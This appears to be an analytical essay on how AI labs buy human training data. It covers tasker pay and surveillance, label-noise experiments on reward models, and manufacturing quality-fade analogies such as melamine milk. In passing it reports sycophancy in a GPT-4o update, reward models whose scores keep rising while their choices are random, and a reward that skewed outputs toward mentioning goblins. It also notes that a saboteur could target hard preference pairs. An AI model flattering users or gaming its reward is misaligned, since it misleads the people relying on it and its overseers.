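Suppose a chemist has eight hours. Writing a problem takes one hour, and checking the solution properly takes another. At $40 a problem, the chemist can write eight unchecked problems for $320 or four checked ones for $160, so skipping the checks earns $160 more. If the lab raises the price to $60 in the hope of getting better work, skipping the checks earns $240 more.

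At a flat $40 an hour, the chemist earns $320 either way, and someone who takes any pride in the work will probably check it. Holmström and Milgrom concluded more generally that if the unmeasured task matters enough, and people will do some of it without extra pay, it can be best to offer no performance pay, even for a task that can be measured perfectly. In one of their examples, paying teachers for test scores may raise the scores while pupils get less help with curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

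The same applies to a vendor's managers. They can spend money on producing items or on verifying degrees, reading work logs and rechecking a suspected cheat's output, but a lab that pays by the item pays them only for the items.

In *digital boss*, Salomons (2026), a former tasker, describes joining an AI training site in late 2025. The site required software that tracked his time and scored his productivity, and the software counted mouse movement as work. Anyone who scored below 65 percent risked restricted access to tasks, even though many tasks involved reading long passages or watching videos for small details. Salomons began moving the mouse while he read. He then stopped taking tasks with reading or video, because they would hurt his score however well he did them.

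That second reaction is more worrying. Wiggling a mouse wastes a little time, but a platform that penalizes people for sitting still will push careful people away from the tasks that need close reading. This is one person's experience on an unnamed platform, and he saw only a small part of the work, but the incentive he describes is the kind Holmström and Milgrom had in mind.

Flat hourly pay doesn't remove the incentive to rush if taskers lose work by being slow, because they are then in effect paid per item. Salomons also writes that tasks had timers, and that the site would give a task to someone else if he ran over.

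### How much checking a bonus needs

Holmström and Milgrom's argument is about tasks that a lab can't measure. If a lab can measure care at least roughly, it still has to turn that noisy measurement into pay. Liu and colleagues, who modeled the coin-flipping taskers discussed earlier, work out how to do this for preference comparisons.

In the model, a tasker chooses η, the share of items to treat carefully, from 0 to 1. More care takes more effort, and each further improvement is at least as hard as the last. The lab benefits from a higher η but can't see it, so it can only check n items and base pay on the results.

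One way to check is to give the tasker some of the same comparisons twice and see whether the answers agree. The chance of agreement on each is

(1 + cη) / 2

where c measures how informative the check is. With c at 0.98, a tasker who is always careful agrees with their own earlier answer 99 percent of the time. Someone who is careful half the time manages 74.5 percent, and someone who flips coins gets 50. This works even when people legitimately disagree about which answer is better. An expert reviewer may simply have different tastes from the tasker, and Liu and colleagues find that self-agreement has its biggest advantage on data where opinion is close to evenly split. It is a test of care, though, and a tasker who is consistently wrong will pass it.

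Any contract has to meet two conditions. The tasker must prefer it to other available work, and the lab must expect the tasker to choose whatever η is best for the tasker. Economists call the second condition the incentive constraint. If the lab wants the tasker to be careful on 90 percent of items, it has to make 90 percent the tasker's own best choice, because writing that requirement into the contract isn't enough.

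Suppose a job takes 20η² dollars' worth of the tasker's effort, and other work would be worth $60 to them. At 90 percent care, being careful on one more percentage point of the items takes about 36 cents' worth of extra effort and raises the expected agreement rate by 0.49 points. The lab therefore has to pay about 73 cents per point of agreement to make the extra effort worthwhile. With a base payment of about $7, the tasker receives $76 on average, which covers the $60 and about $16 of effort.

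If the check is only half as informative, the lab has to pay about $1.47 for each point of agreement, and the base payment that keeps the average cost unchanged is minus $30. This means the tasker would have to pay $30 to start work. Ordinary workers can't afford the extreme contracts that weak checks require.

People also dislike gambling with their income. A careful tasker can score badly by bad luck, so the lab has to pay extra to make up for the risk. This is the main reason why the lab does worse than it would if it could see η directly. Liu and colleagues call the difference a gap, and they calculate how quickly it shrinks as the lab checks more items:

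- Under a binary contract, the tasker gets a base payment plus a bonus for passing a test. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n).
- Under a linear contract, pay rises steadily with the share of checks the tasker passes. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and no other kind of contract can beat that rate.

Raising the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the gap to about a quarter of its former size under a linear contract, but only to about 44 percent under a binary contract. The binary contract's bonus does worse because taskers adjust their effort. With few checks, a tasker needs to be well above the pass mark to be safe from bad luck. With more checks, luck matters less, so the tasker can ease off and stay just above the mark, which offsets part of the lab's gain from better measurement.

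An earlier result by Frick, Iijima and Ishii was much more favorable to bonuses, with a gap that shrinks exponentially, but it assumed that agents choose from a short list of effort levels. If the only options were "careful" and "random", the lab could soon tell them apart. A real tasker can be slightly less careful today than yesterday, which is much harder to detect.

Bonuses still have one advantage, because a pass mark gives the lab more direct control over effort than a sliding scale does, as Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*. They extend the analysis to other kinds of data, including written answers, and find the same slow rate for bonuses. They also conclude that gold questions should have indisputable answers and look like ordinary work.

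An experiment tested these ideas with 90 people on Prolific. Each person compared nine pairs of chatbot answers and chose the safer one in each pair. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions looked like the others. For the other 45, the same two questions included an instruction to select a particular answer.

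People who got both disguised gold questions right averaged 92.2 percent on the other seven items, while those who missed at least one averaged 81.1 percent. With the instructed questions, the averages were 90.3 and 83.3 percent. The disguised questions therefore separated careful people from careless ones better, with a gap of 11 points compared with 7.

This evidence is modest. An 11-point gap on seven items is less than one extra mistake per person. Everyone could earn the bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anybody work harder. Two gold questions are also very few. Someone flipping a coin would get both right a quarter of the time, but would get 20 right only about one time in a million. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, or up to a hundred.

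### When the agent is a company

Both models are about one person who does the work and gets paid for it. A lab usually contracts with a vendor instead, which changes the problem in several ways, some of them helpful.

A company can bear more risk than a freelancer. Liu and colleagues show that if the agent cares only about average income, and payments can vary as much as necessary, the gap disappears however few items the lab checks. The lab just needs to make a lot of money depend on each check, as the $1,250 penalty in the earlier example does. No tasker could accept that penalty, but a vendor might. If 2 percent of the vendor's items are bad even when it works carefully, it should expect to lose about $500 on a batch of 1,000, which it could cover by charging 50 cents more per item.

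Still, an unlucky sample with three bad items would cost the vendor $3,750 of its $10,000 profit on the batch. A large vendor with many clients could absorb that loss, but a small one with a single big client would be nearly as nervous as the freelancer.

A vendor also has a reputation, which most taskers can't build. According to Dzieza, confidentiality agreements prevent taskers from building seniority or relationships that outlast a project. Someone who wrote excellent chemistry problems for a famous lab can't put the details on a résumé. The vendor can advertise its record in general terms, so it has more to gain from a good name. It also has more to lose from a scandal, provided that the lab discovers the problem and other buyers hear about it.

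The harder problem is that people within the vendor may have different incentives, including the salesperson who promised the delivery date, the manager who sets the target times and the reviewer who passes the work. The lab may put a large quality bonus in its contract, but the tasker who decides whether to check a solution may never hear of it. Unless the vendor passes the reward for quality on to the people who do the work, the bonus won't change their behaviour.

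In the models, the tasker chooses how carefully to work but can't alter the test results. A vendor that supplies its own quality figures can influence the results by choosing which items to review and which findings to report. If a bonus depends on those figures, the cheapest way for the vendor to earn it may be to stop looking for errors.

### How the pressure reaches taskers

Dzieza's reporting on Mercor shows how a change in a lab's order can put pressure on workers. If the lab changes its specification after the first batch, each task may take longer and cost more than the vendor estimated. The vendor then cuts pay or tries to get people to work faster.

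Suppose a vendor charges $600 for a rubric and expects the work to take eight hours at $50 an hour, which leaves it $200. If new instructions push the time to ten hours, it keeps only $100. The vendor could ask the lab for more money and risk losing the order to a rival, or it could keep the target at eight hours and leave the taskers to deal with the extra two hours of work.

The taskers' experiences fit this pattern. Katya, the writer whose first project ended within days, later joined an almost identical project that also required her to defeat the model. She had the same time per task and earned $8 an hour less. Nearly every worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the demands grew, the time shrank and the pay fell. Mercor replaced people who couldn't keep up with new recruits.

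Replacing taskers costs a vendor very little because they are independent contractors, who are owed nothing while they wait for work, and software handles many of the interviews. A surplus of taskers also makes everyone hurry. On one of Katya's projects, managers announced new tasks half an hour ahead, and hundreds of people then raced to claim them while a bar on the screen showed how many were left. Someone who spent an extra hour checking an answer would find fewer tasks remaining.

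Dzieza describes another pay cut on the Meta project that involved tagging Instagram videos. About 5,000 people were doing this for $21 an hour when Mercor announced in November 2025 that the project was ending because of "scope changes". Mercor then invited them to a new project, Nova, which turned out to be the same job at $16 an hour. The support and help channels were gone, and there were no team leaders to answer questions. If 5,000 people each worked ten hours a week, the cut would save $250,000 a week. The price Meta paid Mercor isn't public, so it's unclear which company kept that money.

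Katya thought that Mercor was testing how little it could pay "without jeopardizing the data". She had no inside knowledge of the decision, but a vendor would want to know this. Such a test would be risky for the lab, because a vendor that cut pay enough to harm the data would have reason not to tell the lab.

Mercor spokesperson Heidi Hagberg replied that project work can pause or end at any time as clients' needs change, and that many complaints came from people who expected something more like a full-time job. Her reply is a reasonable answer to complaints about job security, but it doesn't address how shorter time limits affect the work.

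The clearest example of that effect is the retail expert who turned to chatbots after her time limit fell from eight hours to three and a half. Chris, who used to write for reality television, responded differently. Mercor could deduct time from his pay if its monitoring program marked it as unproductive. He sometimes saw people post in Slack that a tricky task had taken longer than the target and that they hoped this was all right, and by the next day they were gone. So he began switching the program off while he read the instructions, and when he ran over the target, he stopped the clock and finished the task unpaid.

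Chris's approach is much better for the lab, which gets honest work, but both approaches give the vendor false information. Suppose a task really takes five hours, the target is three and a half, and the pay is $50 an hour. A worker who records all five hours risks removal. One who does the last hour and a half unpaid earns $175, or $35 for each hour worked. One who uses a chatbot might finish in two hours, leave the clock running until the target, and earn the same $175.

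Over time, the project loses people who are careful and record their hours honestly. It keeps those who are exceptionally fast, those who can afford to work unpaid hours and those who cheat. All of them report three and a half hours, so a manager who checks the time records will conclude that the target is realistic and may lower it again.

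## Why labs notice bad data late

The harm from bad data is usually hard for a lab to see, and even harder to trace to the vendor that caused it. A vendor tempted to hide bad work has to guess how likely the lab is to find out. Hiding it would rarely be worthwhile if the harm were obvious as soon as the lab trained on the data.

### Tracing a weak result to one batch

Suppose a lab trains a model on 20 batches of 10,000 items each, and 3,000 items in one batch are spam. The spam is 30 percent of that batch but only 1.5 percent of the training data. The lab then tests the model on 500 chemistry questions, and the model gets 79 percent right instead of the expected 80. Chance typically moves a score on a test that size by nearly two points, so the lab has no reason to suspect anything.

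A lab would notice a five-point drop, but any of the 20 batches or a change in the training method could have caused it. Liu and colleagues, one of whom works at Meta, call the finished model's performance an "aggregate, delayed, and noisy proxy" for any one tasker's effort. A batch's effect should be easier to find because a batch is larger than one tasker's work, but the model's performance is still an aggregate, delayed and noisy measure of the batch's quality.

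The most direct way to test whether a batch of data caused a problem is to retrain the model without it. Testing 20 batches this way could take 20 extra training runs. Researchers have looked for methods that use less computing power by estimating how much each training item contributed to a particular answer. According to *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), existing methods still need too much computing power and memory to work well on modern models. *DebugLM* (2026) says the methods' results are approximate and become unstable when a model is trained in several stages, as chatbots are.

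Tracing a fault can take months even when the fault is easy to count and the lab has all the records. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins more often in their answers. In November 2025, staff found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175 percent after the launch of GPT-5.1, but they weren't very worried. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and staff noticed that a "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. They eventually found that a reward meant to encourage the personality gave higher scores to answers that mentioned creatures. By then, GPT-5.5 was already in training, and its training data contained many more mentions of goblins.

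That fault came from OpenAI itself, and anyone could find it by searching for a word. Wrong chemistry answers from a vendor are harder to find because they share no word to search for.

### How much bad data a model can absorb

In several recent experiments, researchers spoiled training data on purpose to measure the effects. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained reward models on HH-RLHF, a public collection of human preference comparisons, after swapping the chosen and rejected answers in some pairs. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a similar test with random labels. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained language models on problems with wrong answer keys, rewarding them for matching the wrong answers.

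| Experiment | Model and task | Bad labels | Loss of accuracy against clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Reward model | 10 percent swapped | 0.9 points |
| *Beyond Binary Preferences* | Reward model | 25 percent random | 3.9 points |
| Zhu and Kang | Language model, maths | 10 percent wrong | 1.5 percent |
| Zhu and Kang | Language model, maths | 50 percent wrong | More than 3 percent |
| Zhu and Kang | Language model, maths | 100 percent wrong | 9.8 percent |
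| Zhu and Kang | Language models, database queries | 62 percent with human errors | 5 to 12 percent |

When around 10 percent of labels are wrong, the loss is small enough for a lab to miss or blame on luck. Suppose a vendor supplies a fifth of a lab's preference comparisons and its taskers flip a coin for every one. Half of the flips will match what a careful tasker would have chosen, so only about 10 percent of the lab's labels will be different. If Wu's result carries over, the lab's reward model will lose about one point of accuracy, even though a fifth of the labels the lab paid for are worthless.

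Accuracy also doesn't capture some of the damage, because it measures how often the reward model gives the better answer a higher score, but not how much higher. In Wu's experiment, the average gap between the two scores halved at 16 percent wrong labels for the smaller model and at 33 percent for the larger one. The smaller model's accuracy was still above 61 percent with 30 percent of labels swapped.

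Wu then had each reward model pick the best of up to 64 chatbot answers to the same prompt, and used a reward model trained on unswapped labels to judge the picks. When half of a model's training labels were wrong, its picks were no better than random. But its own scores for those picks kept rising as it chose from more answers. The highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of four, even if the scores are meaningless, so a lab that watched only those scores would think everything was working.

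Zhu and Kang found that average reward can also be a misleading signal. They rewarded a language model for matching wrong maths answers that it had given before training. The model matched them easily, and its average reward was 149 percent higher than on clean data, even though it learned less. A tasker who pastes a chatbot's wrong answer into an answer key could cause the same problem if the lab's model tends to make the same mistake.

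Some earlier researchers concluded that wrong answer keys were nearly harmless. One team reported that training on only wrong answers lowered scores on a maths test by less than 5 percent. Zhu and Kang checked that team's data and found that at least 16 percent of the "wrong" answers were right.

The database experiment is closer to what a lab might buy, because its data contained real human mistakes. The researchers corrected 372 of the answers to 600 questions from a public dataset called BIRD, then trained five models on each version. Models trained on the faulty version scored 5 to 12 percent lower, which is a large loss, but the researchers could measure it only because they had the corrected version. A lab with only the faulty data would have one score and nothing to compare it with.

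An average can also hide a loss in the area the lab cares about most. When 25 percent of its labels were random, the reward model in *Beyond Binary Preferences* lost about one point on safety questions and eight on reasoning.

Careless taskers may do more harm than random errors do, because they are more likely to guess when a comparison is difficult. Wu found that swapping the labels on the 30 percent of pairs that were hardest to tell apart reversed 40 percent of the smaller reward model's preferences. Swapping the easiest 30 percent reversed 23 percent. (A saboteur could choose the hard pairs deliberately.)

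However, Wu's 0.9-point drop may be unusually small because HH-RLHF already contained many noisy labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 39 percent of its labels are noisy. If all of those are simply wrong, swapping a random tenth of the labels corrects some while spoiling others, and the share of wrong labels rises only from 39 to 41 percent. A lab with cleaner data might see a bigger drop. All of these experiments also used public datasets, and Wu's models were tiny compared with a large lab's, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

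### Why taskers don't warn the lab

The people making the data often know about bad work long before it could show up in a model, but many can't warn the client because they don't know who the client is.

Contracts can also restrict what taskers say about their work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese text of Dzieza's investigation, describes a Mercor agreement under which taskers may say only that they provide expertise in some field to help a leading AI lab improve its models. Taskers are so afraid of breaking these rules that they invent second code names for their projects. In public forums, people on a project called Raven might call it Poe. A lab employee searching for complaints would need to know both names.

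Taskers also see too little of a project to judge how serious a problem is. Members of one team, called "Management Consulting World No. 133", could only guess whether hundreds or thousands of people were on the project. A tasker who sees ten colleagues submitting junk can't tell whether the problem is small and local or affects a tenth of the batch.

Some taskers do know the client. Contractors on OpenAI's Project Lily know that they are rating ChatGPT, and *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) quotes a guide that tells them to escalate conversations with potential safety concerns or personal information. They can therefore report some problems, but a colleague who submits junk doesn't fit either category.

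Labs have a reasonable motive for secrecy, since their orders show rivals what they are working on. But secrecy also keeps vendors from knowing how labs use their data. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at labs and vendors for a newsletter by the research group Epoch AI. When they asked a vendor's founder how customers used its products, the founder said this would be "pretty hard to answer". A vendor that doesn't know how its data is used may not know which errors matter.

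A lab could hear from taskers without giving up its anonymity. For example, it could require every project to include a reporting form that goes to the lab's staff instead of the vendor's.

### The lab's own buyers

Labs don't publish how they judge the staff who buy data, so outsiders can only infer the staff's incentives. A manager who has to buy 10,000 graded answers by the end of the quarter is in much the same position as the vendor's project manager. Refusing 2,000 doubtful answers means missing the target now, while accepting them might make the model slightly worse in several months, when nobody is likely to trace the problem back to that decision.

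In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert says that vendors have limited supply and favour customers with big budgets and well-known names. A smaller lab may therefore worry that complaining will put it at the back of the queue. Lambert, who has bought human data for the AI company Hugging Face, also says that few teams have time to make full use of the data they buy. If a batch sits unused for months, its mistakes can go unnoticed for that long.

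Buyers have more reason to be picky when they have to train on the data themselves, because bad data will hurt their own models. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that researchers on different teams drive Google DeepMind's purchases of training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks. The drawback of this arrangement is that one team may not hear about another's bad experience with a vendor.

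A lab can also ignore a warning because its results look good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people and encourage their doubts and anger. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but automated tests and a small user trial looked good, so OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025. It began withdrawing it three days later. The case wasn't about purchased data, but a lab buying data would face a similar choice if its test results were good and a reviewer was uneasy.

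### How labs can catch bad data sooner

Labs have a strong financial reason to check data before they train on it. Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task for a training environment costs roughly $200 to $2,000. Mechanize, a vendor, estimates that a lab spends about $2,400 on compute to train on each task. A bad task can therefore waste more money in training than it cost to buy.

One common check is to have a model try each task many times. Several interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2 or 3 percent, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A task that the model never solves may have a wrong answer key, but it may just be hard. If the true success rate is 2 percent, there is a 27 percent chance that all 64 attempts will fail. One founder's solution was to have a second person solve the task without seeing the answer. The model's success rate alone may not reveal a wrong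 answer that a tasker copied from a chatbot, because the lab's model may make the same mistake and be marked correct.

A lab can compare whole batches with small training runs. It trains some copies of the same model on vendor A's batch and others on vendor B's, then gives them all the same test. This solves much of the attribution problem, because a batch with 30 percent spam makes up all of a copy's new training data instead of a twentieth. Lengthening the test from 500 questions to 5,000 also helps, because luck then typically moves the score by only about 0.6 points.

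Wu's results suggest that this kind of comparison can work. Statistical tests on several reward models trained from different random starting points detected swapped labels even when only 10 percent were swapped. But the lab needs data it already trusts and has to pay for the extra runs. The comparison can also miss problems that appear only when changes are combined. OpenAI had tested the changes in its GPT-4o update separately, and each had looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that together they may have caused the flattery.

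Reading the data is slower than testing it but can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. People found the bug by looking through the data months after it was released, and correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

A lab that uses several vendors can compare their work. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, requires most of them to use specific technical frameworks, and has built a platform for dealing with them. Shared formats should make it easier to give two vendors the same task and compare the results. However, Kourabi and Patel think Anthropic's main aim is to lower prices. That could encourage vendors to cut corners if Anthropic's checks are weak.

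Labs can credibly threaten to switch vendors. Several mostly stopped using Scale after its deal with Meta, even though Scale's revenue had exceeded $1.4 billion in 2024. Meta has reportedly turned to Scale's competitors, which suggests that labs could also leave over quality. Most environment companies have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers, so losing a customer could ruin them.

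Some labs are bringing the work in-house. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI is building its own human data team and already has a private platform, Feather, for contractors' work. A lab that runs the platform can record who submitted each item and how long it took, without asking a vendor. It still has to assign someone to review those records and give them enough time to do it before the next training run.

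## Quality fade in outsourced manufacturing and how far the comparison holds

A lab that found nothing wrong with a vendor's first few batches may check the next ones less carefully. Paul Midler, whose firm managed suppliers for American importers buying from Chinese factories, described a similar problem in a 2007 article, *Quality Fade: China's Greatest Business Challenge*. He defined quality fade as "the deliberate and secret habit of widening profit margins" by using worse materials. The first sample is good, but the factory leaves out a little more in each later production run, and the importer usually doesn't notice.

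### The shampoo factory

Midler's book *Poorly Made in China* (2009) follows Johnson Carter, an importer that sold bubble bath, soap and shampoo to American retailers. The company chose a factory in Shantou that seemed desperate for business, according to *Playing the game of situational advantage*, a review of the book in the South China Morning Post. In *On the multitudinous perils of Chinese sourcing and manufacturing*, the blogger performativebafflement quotes the book at length and puts the price at around 30 cents a bottle. Bernie, who ran Johnson Carter, knew what the bottles, labels and freight cost, and couldn't see how the factory would make any money.

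In *Paul Midler, Poorly Made in China* (2009), an online discussion of his book, Midler explained that many factories set a low price to win the order, because changing suppliers is expensive. Once the importer had relaxed and the orders were secure, the factory could gradually raise its prices and then make the product more cheaply.

The factory in the book substituted fragrances, underfilled bottles and gradually made the bottles with less plastic. It also packed shampoo in weaker cardboard boxes, which the blogger guesses saved about a penny a box. Stacks of boxes collapsed in an American warehouse, the bottles broke, and liquid soap covered the floor.

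Small cuts in quality are hard to catch if the buyer compares each delivery only with the one before. Suppose a factory reduces the plastic in a bottle by 2 percent every run. Each change could pass for ordinary variation, but after six runs the bottle has lost more than 11 percent of its plastic. The buyer could catch this by weighing a new bottle against the original sample. Midler's article describes a loss of about this size in a more dangerous product, an aluminium system that holds up tons of wet concrete on building sites. One part weighed less than 90 percent of what its American designer had specified.

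The shampoo factory lost little when it was caught. At worst it had to remake the goods properly, and it could sell a refused shipment in another country. It insisted on full payment before shipping, while Johnson Carter could wait up to six months for the retailers to pay. Any threat by Johnson Carter to switch suppliers was weak because a new one would take a long time to set up and might lower quality too. Importers also hid their suppliers' names from competitors, so a bad factory's reputation hardly suffered.

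Testing by outside laboratories didn't solve the problem either. Midler worked with a liquid soap maker that sent ten samples to the same laboratory. Nine failed, and the company forwarded the one passing result to its American customer, who placed an order.

These are one middleman's stories, and they don't show how common quality fade was. Midler puts some of the blame on Chinese business culture, but payment in advance, costly switching and secrecy would tempt a factory anywhere. Studebaker (2007), in *Quality fade a growing problem in Western manufacturing*, argued that the practice wasn't just Chinese. The blogger, who also had goods made in China, thinks Midler and Bernie made things easy for the factory, when they could have split the work between two or three suppliers and put their own inspectors on the factory floor. If so, the importer chose some of its dependence on the factory.

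### Melamine and the protein test

Midler calls the Chinese milk scandal of 2008 the worst case of quality fade. By his account, farmers and milk-collection centres first watered down their milk. The milk companies noticed and began testing for protein, so the farmers and collectors started adding melamine, an industrial chemical used in plastics.

Melamine worked because the usual tests measure nitrogen and use it to estimate protein. Protein is about 16 percent nitrogen, so a laboratory multiplies the nitrogen in a milk sample by 6.38. IRGC's *Emerging food safety risks* (2010) gives melamine's nitrogen content as 67 percent, so one gram registers as more than four grams of protein. Suppose a litre of milk contains 32 grams of protein and a collector replaces a fifth of the milk with water. The litre now has 6.4 grams less protein, but adding about 1.5 grams of melamine would bring the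 test result back to normal.

The melamine caused kidney stones in infants. *The Melamine Incident* (Gossner, Schlundt and colleagues, 2009) reports 294,000 cases, including 51,900 hospitalisations and six deaths. Even harm on this scale took months to become public. Companies seem to have received complaints about sick babies by December 2007, and the first child died in May 2008. Sanlu, the manufacturer at the centre of the scandal, confirmed on 2 August that its formula was contaminated, but the public didn't learn of it until September.

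In 2004, 13 babies died after drinking formula made from starch and sugar, and China responded with strict nutrition requirements. IRGC argues that these rules gave producers a reason to fake protein, because real protein was expensive. Experts at a later workshop concluded that buyers need both a nitrogen test and a test for the amino acids that make up protein, according to AOCS's *Melamine analysis at the forefront*.

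An order for training data can have the same weakness. The easy way to check a "stumper" is to see whether the model's answer differs from the tasker's answer key. An easy problem with a wrong key passes this check just as a hard problem with a correct key does. The wrong key costs less to produce and, like melamine, pushes the result in the direction the buyer pays for. A second chemist who solves the problem without seeing the key would catch the error.

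More frequent testing helps less when the test is weak. In *Economically Motivated Adulteration in Farming Supply Chains*, Levi, Singhvi and Zheng model a manufacturer that buys from many farms and mixes their output before testing it. They distinguish known additives, for which accurate tests exist, from unknown ones, which the manufacturer may detect only when the mix contains a lot of them. With unknown additives, the risk of adulteration is higher when the manufacturer buys from many small farms, even if it can trace every unit to its source. One small farm's cheating barely changes the mix, much as one tasker's spam barely changes a batch of data.

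Levi and colleagues also warn that investing in quality without better tests can backfire, because farms may feel safe cheating a moderate amount. Some manufacturers now store a sample from each farm before mixing. A data vendor can achieve the same purpose by recording who wrote each item.

### Inspecting at delivery or paying later

After these scandals, researchers in operations management studied how a buyer could stop a supplier from secretly making goods more cheaply. Babich and Tang (2012), in *Managing Opportunistic Supplier Product Adulteration*, compared three arrangements:

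- Under inspection, the buyer tests the goods at delivery and pays immediately if they pass.
- Under deferred payment, the buyer waits for a set period and pays only if customers have found no adulteration by then.
- The combined arrangement uses both.

In their model, the buyer can't fully monitor the supplier, adulterated goods cost less to make, and customers discover defects over time. The buyer and supplier may also pay different interest rates. Levi and colleagues point out that models of this kind treat the chance of detection as given, so a supplier in them can't lower it by cheating more subtly.

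Babich and Tang found that deferred payment can deter adulteration completely, but inspection can't. One possible reason is that if inspection deterred all cheating, the buyer would be paying to inspect goods that were always sound, and would be tempted to stop. The supplier could then cheat again.

To see how deferral works, take the earlier vendor that charges $50 an item, saves $25 by being careless, and so needs to face at least a 50 percent chance of losing the payment before careful work pays better. Suppose the chance that a careless batch has come to light after T months is

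1 − e^(−λT)

where λ measures how quickly faults emerge. With λ at 0.23, the chance reaches 50 percent after about three months, so the lab should wait that long before paying.

Delaying payment costs the vendor interest, because it has to pay its taskers in the meantime. A careful batch of 1,000 items costs it $40,000 to produce. At 12 percent annual interest, a three-month delay would take $1,200 out of a $10,000 profit, and a two-year delay would take $9,600. The speed of discovery and the supplier's cost of borrowing therefore matter a lot in the model. The lab also has to wait longer when the vendor can save more by being careless. If carelessness saved $35 an item, the lab would need a 70 percent chance of discovering it before paying, which takes more than five months.

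Babich and Tang prefer deferred payment to inspection when the supplier has little incentive to adulterate the product, or when the consequences of adulteration are minor. The choice also depends on the cost of inspection relative to its accuracy and on the buyer's liability for bad products. Babich and Tang found no benefit from combining the two methods, since one or the other always did just as well.

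*Sourcing with Deferred Payment and Inspection under Supplier Product Adulteration Risk* (Rui and Lai, 2015) reached a different conclusion about combining them. Its model lets the buyer choose how much to order and allows for more general patterns in how defects are discovered. It found that the buyer should sometimes hold back the whole payment and sometimes only part of it. For example, if 80 percent of careless batches came to light within six months, the lab could pay $18.75 an item at delivery and hold back $31.25. A careless vendor would then lose an average of $25 an item, the same amount it saved by being careless.

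According to the journal's summary, in Production and Operations Management's *Research and Management Insights* (2015), deferral generally works better for buyers with a small market or a low profit margin, and inspection works better for buyers with neither. The two can also complement each other. With deferral, buyers generally order less than would be ideal if they could trust the supplier, which isn't the case with inspection. If the result carried over to data, a large lab that expects to earn a lot from its model would lean towards inspection.

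### How training data resembles shampoo

A data vendor can put its best chemists and most careful reviewers on a pilot batch, then replace them once it wins the main order. The lab sees the answers but not how long the chemist spent on them, whether a second person checked the solution, or how well the new recruits know chemistry. These hidden inputs are like the plastic in the bottle, and a vendor can reduce them a little at a time, for instance by having reviewers read 45 percent of items instead of 50.

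Secrecy also protects bad suppliers in both trades. A lab that hides its orders from rivals is unlikely to warn them about a vendor.

The resemblance is weaker on margins. Mercor and Appen also have to cover staff, software and recruiting from what they keep after paying contractors, so their final profit may be thin, but neither is obviously selling at cost to win orders. A vendor that bids far below its rivals for one large contract might be selling at cost.

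Switching vendors is hard for a lab because the new vendor must find suitable experts and learn the specification. But large labs already buy from several vendors and can leave one quickly, as happened to Scale. They are in a better position than Johnson Carter, which bought from one factory and paid it in advance.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A lab can keep every item as the vendor delivered it, whereas customers use up shampoo. If the vendor dismisses a tasker for using a chatbot, the lab can review that person's earlier work, provided it knows which items they wrote. It can also recheck an old batch with a better model or hire another chemist to read it. Midler saw a supplier mix rejected plywood into later shipments, where nobody had time to examine every piece. A lab could search each new batch for items it has already rejected, although a vendor could reword them.

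On the other hand, bad data may never become apparent in use. A collapsed box is obvious, and melamine eventually made children ill, but a model trained on some bad labels may lose too little accuracy for even the lab to notice. The lab's customers are even less likely to notice, and they can't tell which vendor was responsible.

Some data also has no agreed correct answer. The aluminium part had a specified weight, so anyone with a scale could settle an argument about it. A tasker who picks the less popular of two answers may have been careless or may have different tastes, so the vendor could dispute the lab's refusal to pay.

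A lab may also ask for harder problems every month as its model improves, whereas a shampoo bottle should be identical from one run to the next. If the error rate rises, the vendor could be spending less on checking, or honest chemists could be struggling with harder work.

### Holding back payment when the harm can't be traced

Deferred payment works only if waiting reveals faults. If only 10 percent of careless batches were ever discovered, withholding the full $50 an item would cost a careless supplier an average of $5 an item, less than the $25 it saved, and waiting longer wouldn't change that.

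The lab could tie payment to the model's performance. In the earlier example, one bad batch out of 20 lowered the expected score on a 500-question test from 80 percent to 79. If the lab paid its vendors only when the model scored at least 79, the bad batch would raise the chance of non-payment from about 29 percent to 50. That might deter a vendor from cheating, but even if every vendor did careful work, there would be about a 29 percent chance that bad luck left them all unpaid. Vendors would also have to trust a score that only the lab could see, when the lab saved money if the score was low.

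*The Impact of Government Inspections on Farms' Adulteration Behaviors*, by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, cites a more encouraging result from research on food. Resende-Filho and Hurley found in 2012 that payment conditional on results can substitute for precise tracing. A lab that can identify the responsible vendor most of the time could therefore make up for its errors in tracing by making more money depend on results, though this doesn't help much if the lab can't tell that anything went wrong.

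A better approach is to hold back part of the price until the lab itself has re-examined the data. Suppose the lab inspects a random sample at delivery and another six months later, when it has more time and may have heard about taskers the vendor dismissed. If the two checks together caught 80 percent of careless batches, the $31.25 holdback from the earlier example would be enough. The lab can also show the vendor the faulty items, which makes a refusal to pay easier to defend.

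The contract would have to say what counts as a fault. This is fairly easy for a wrong answer key, a copied solution or a tasker without the required degree. It is much harder for a single preference choice, so a lab buying preference comparisons would do better to pay for consistency across many items.

Holding back money also favours large vendors. If every client paid in full but 90 days late, Mercor would need more than $320 million to keep paying contractors at the June 2026 rate. It could manage this after its latest funding round, but a small vendor might go bankrupt or make its taskers wait for their wages. Holding back only part of the price reduces the problem.

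### Whether data gets worse during a contract

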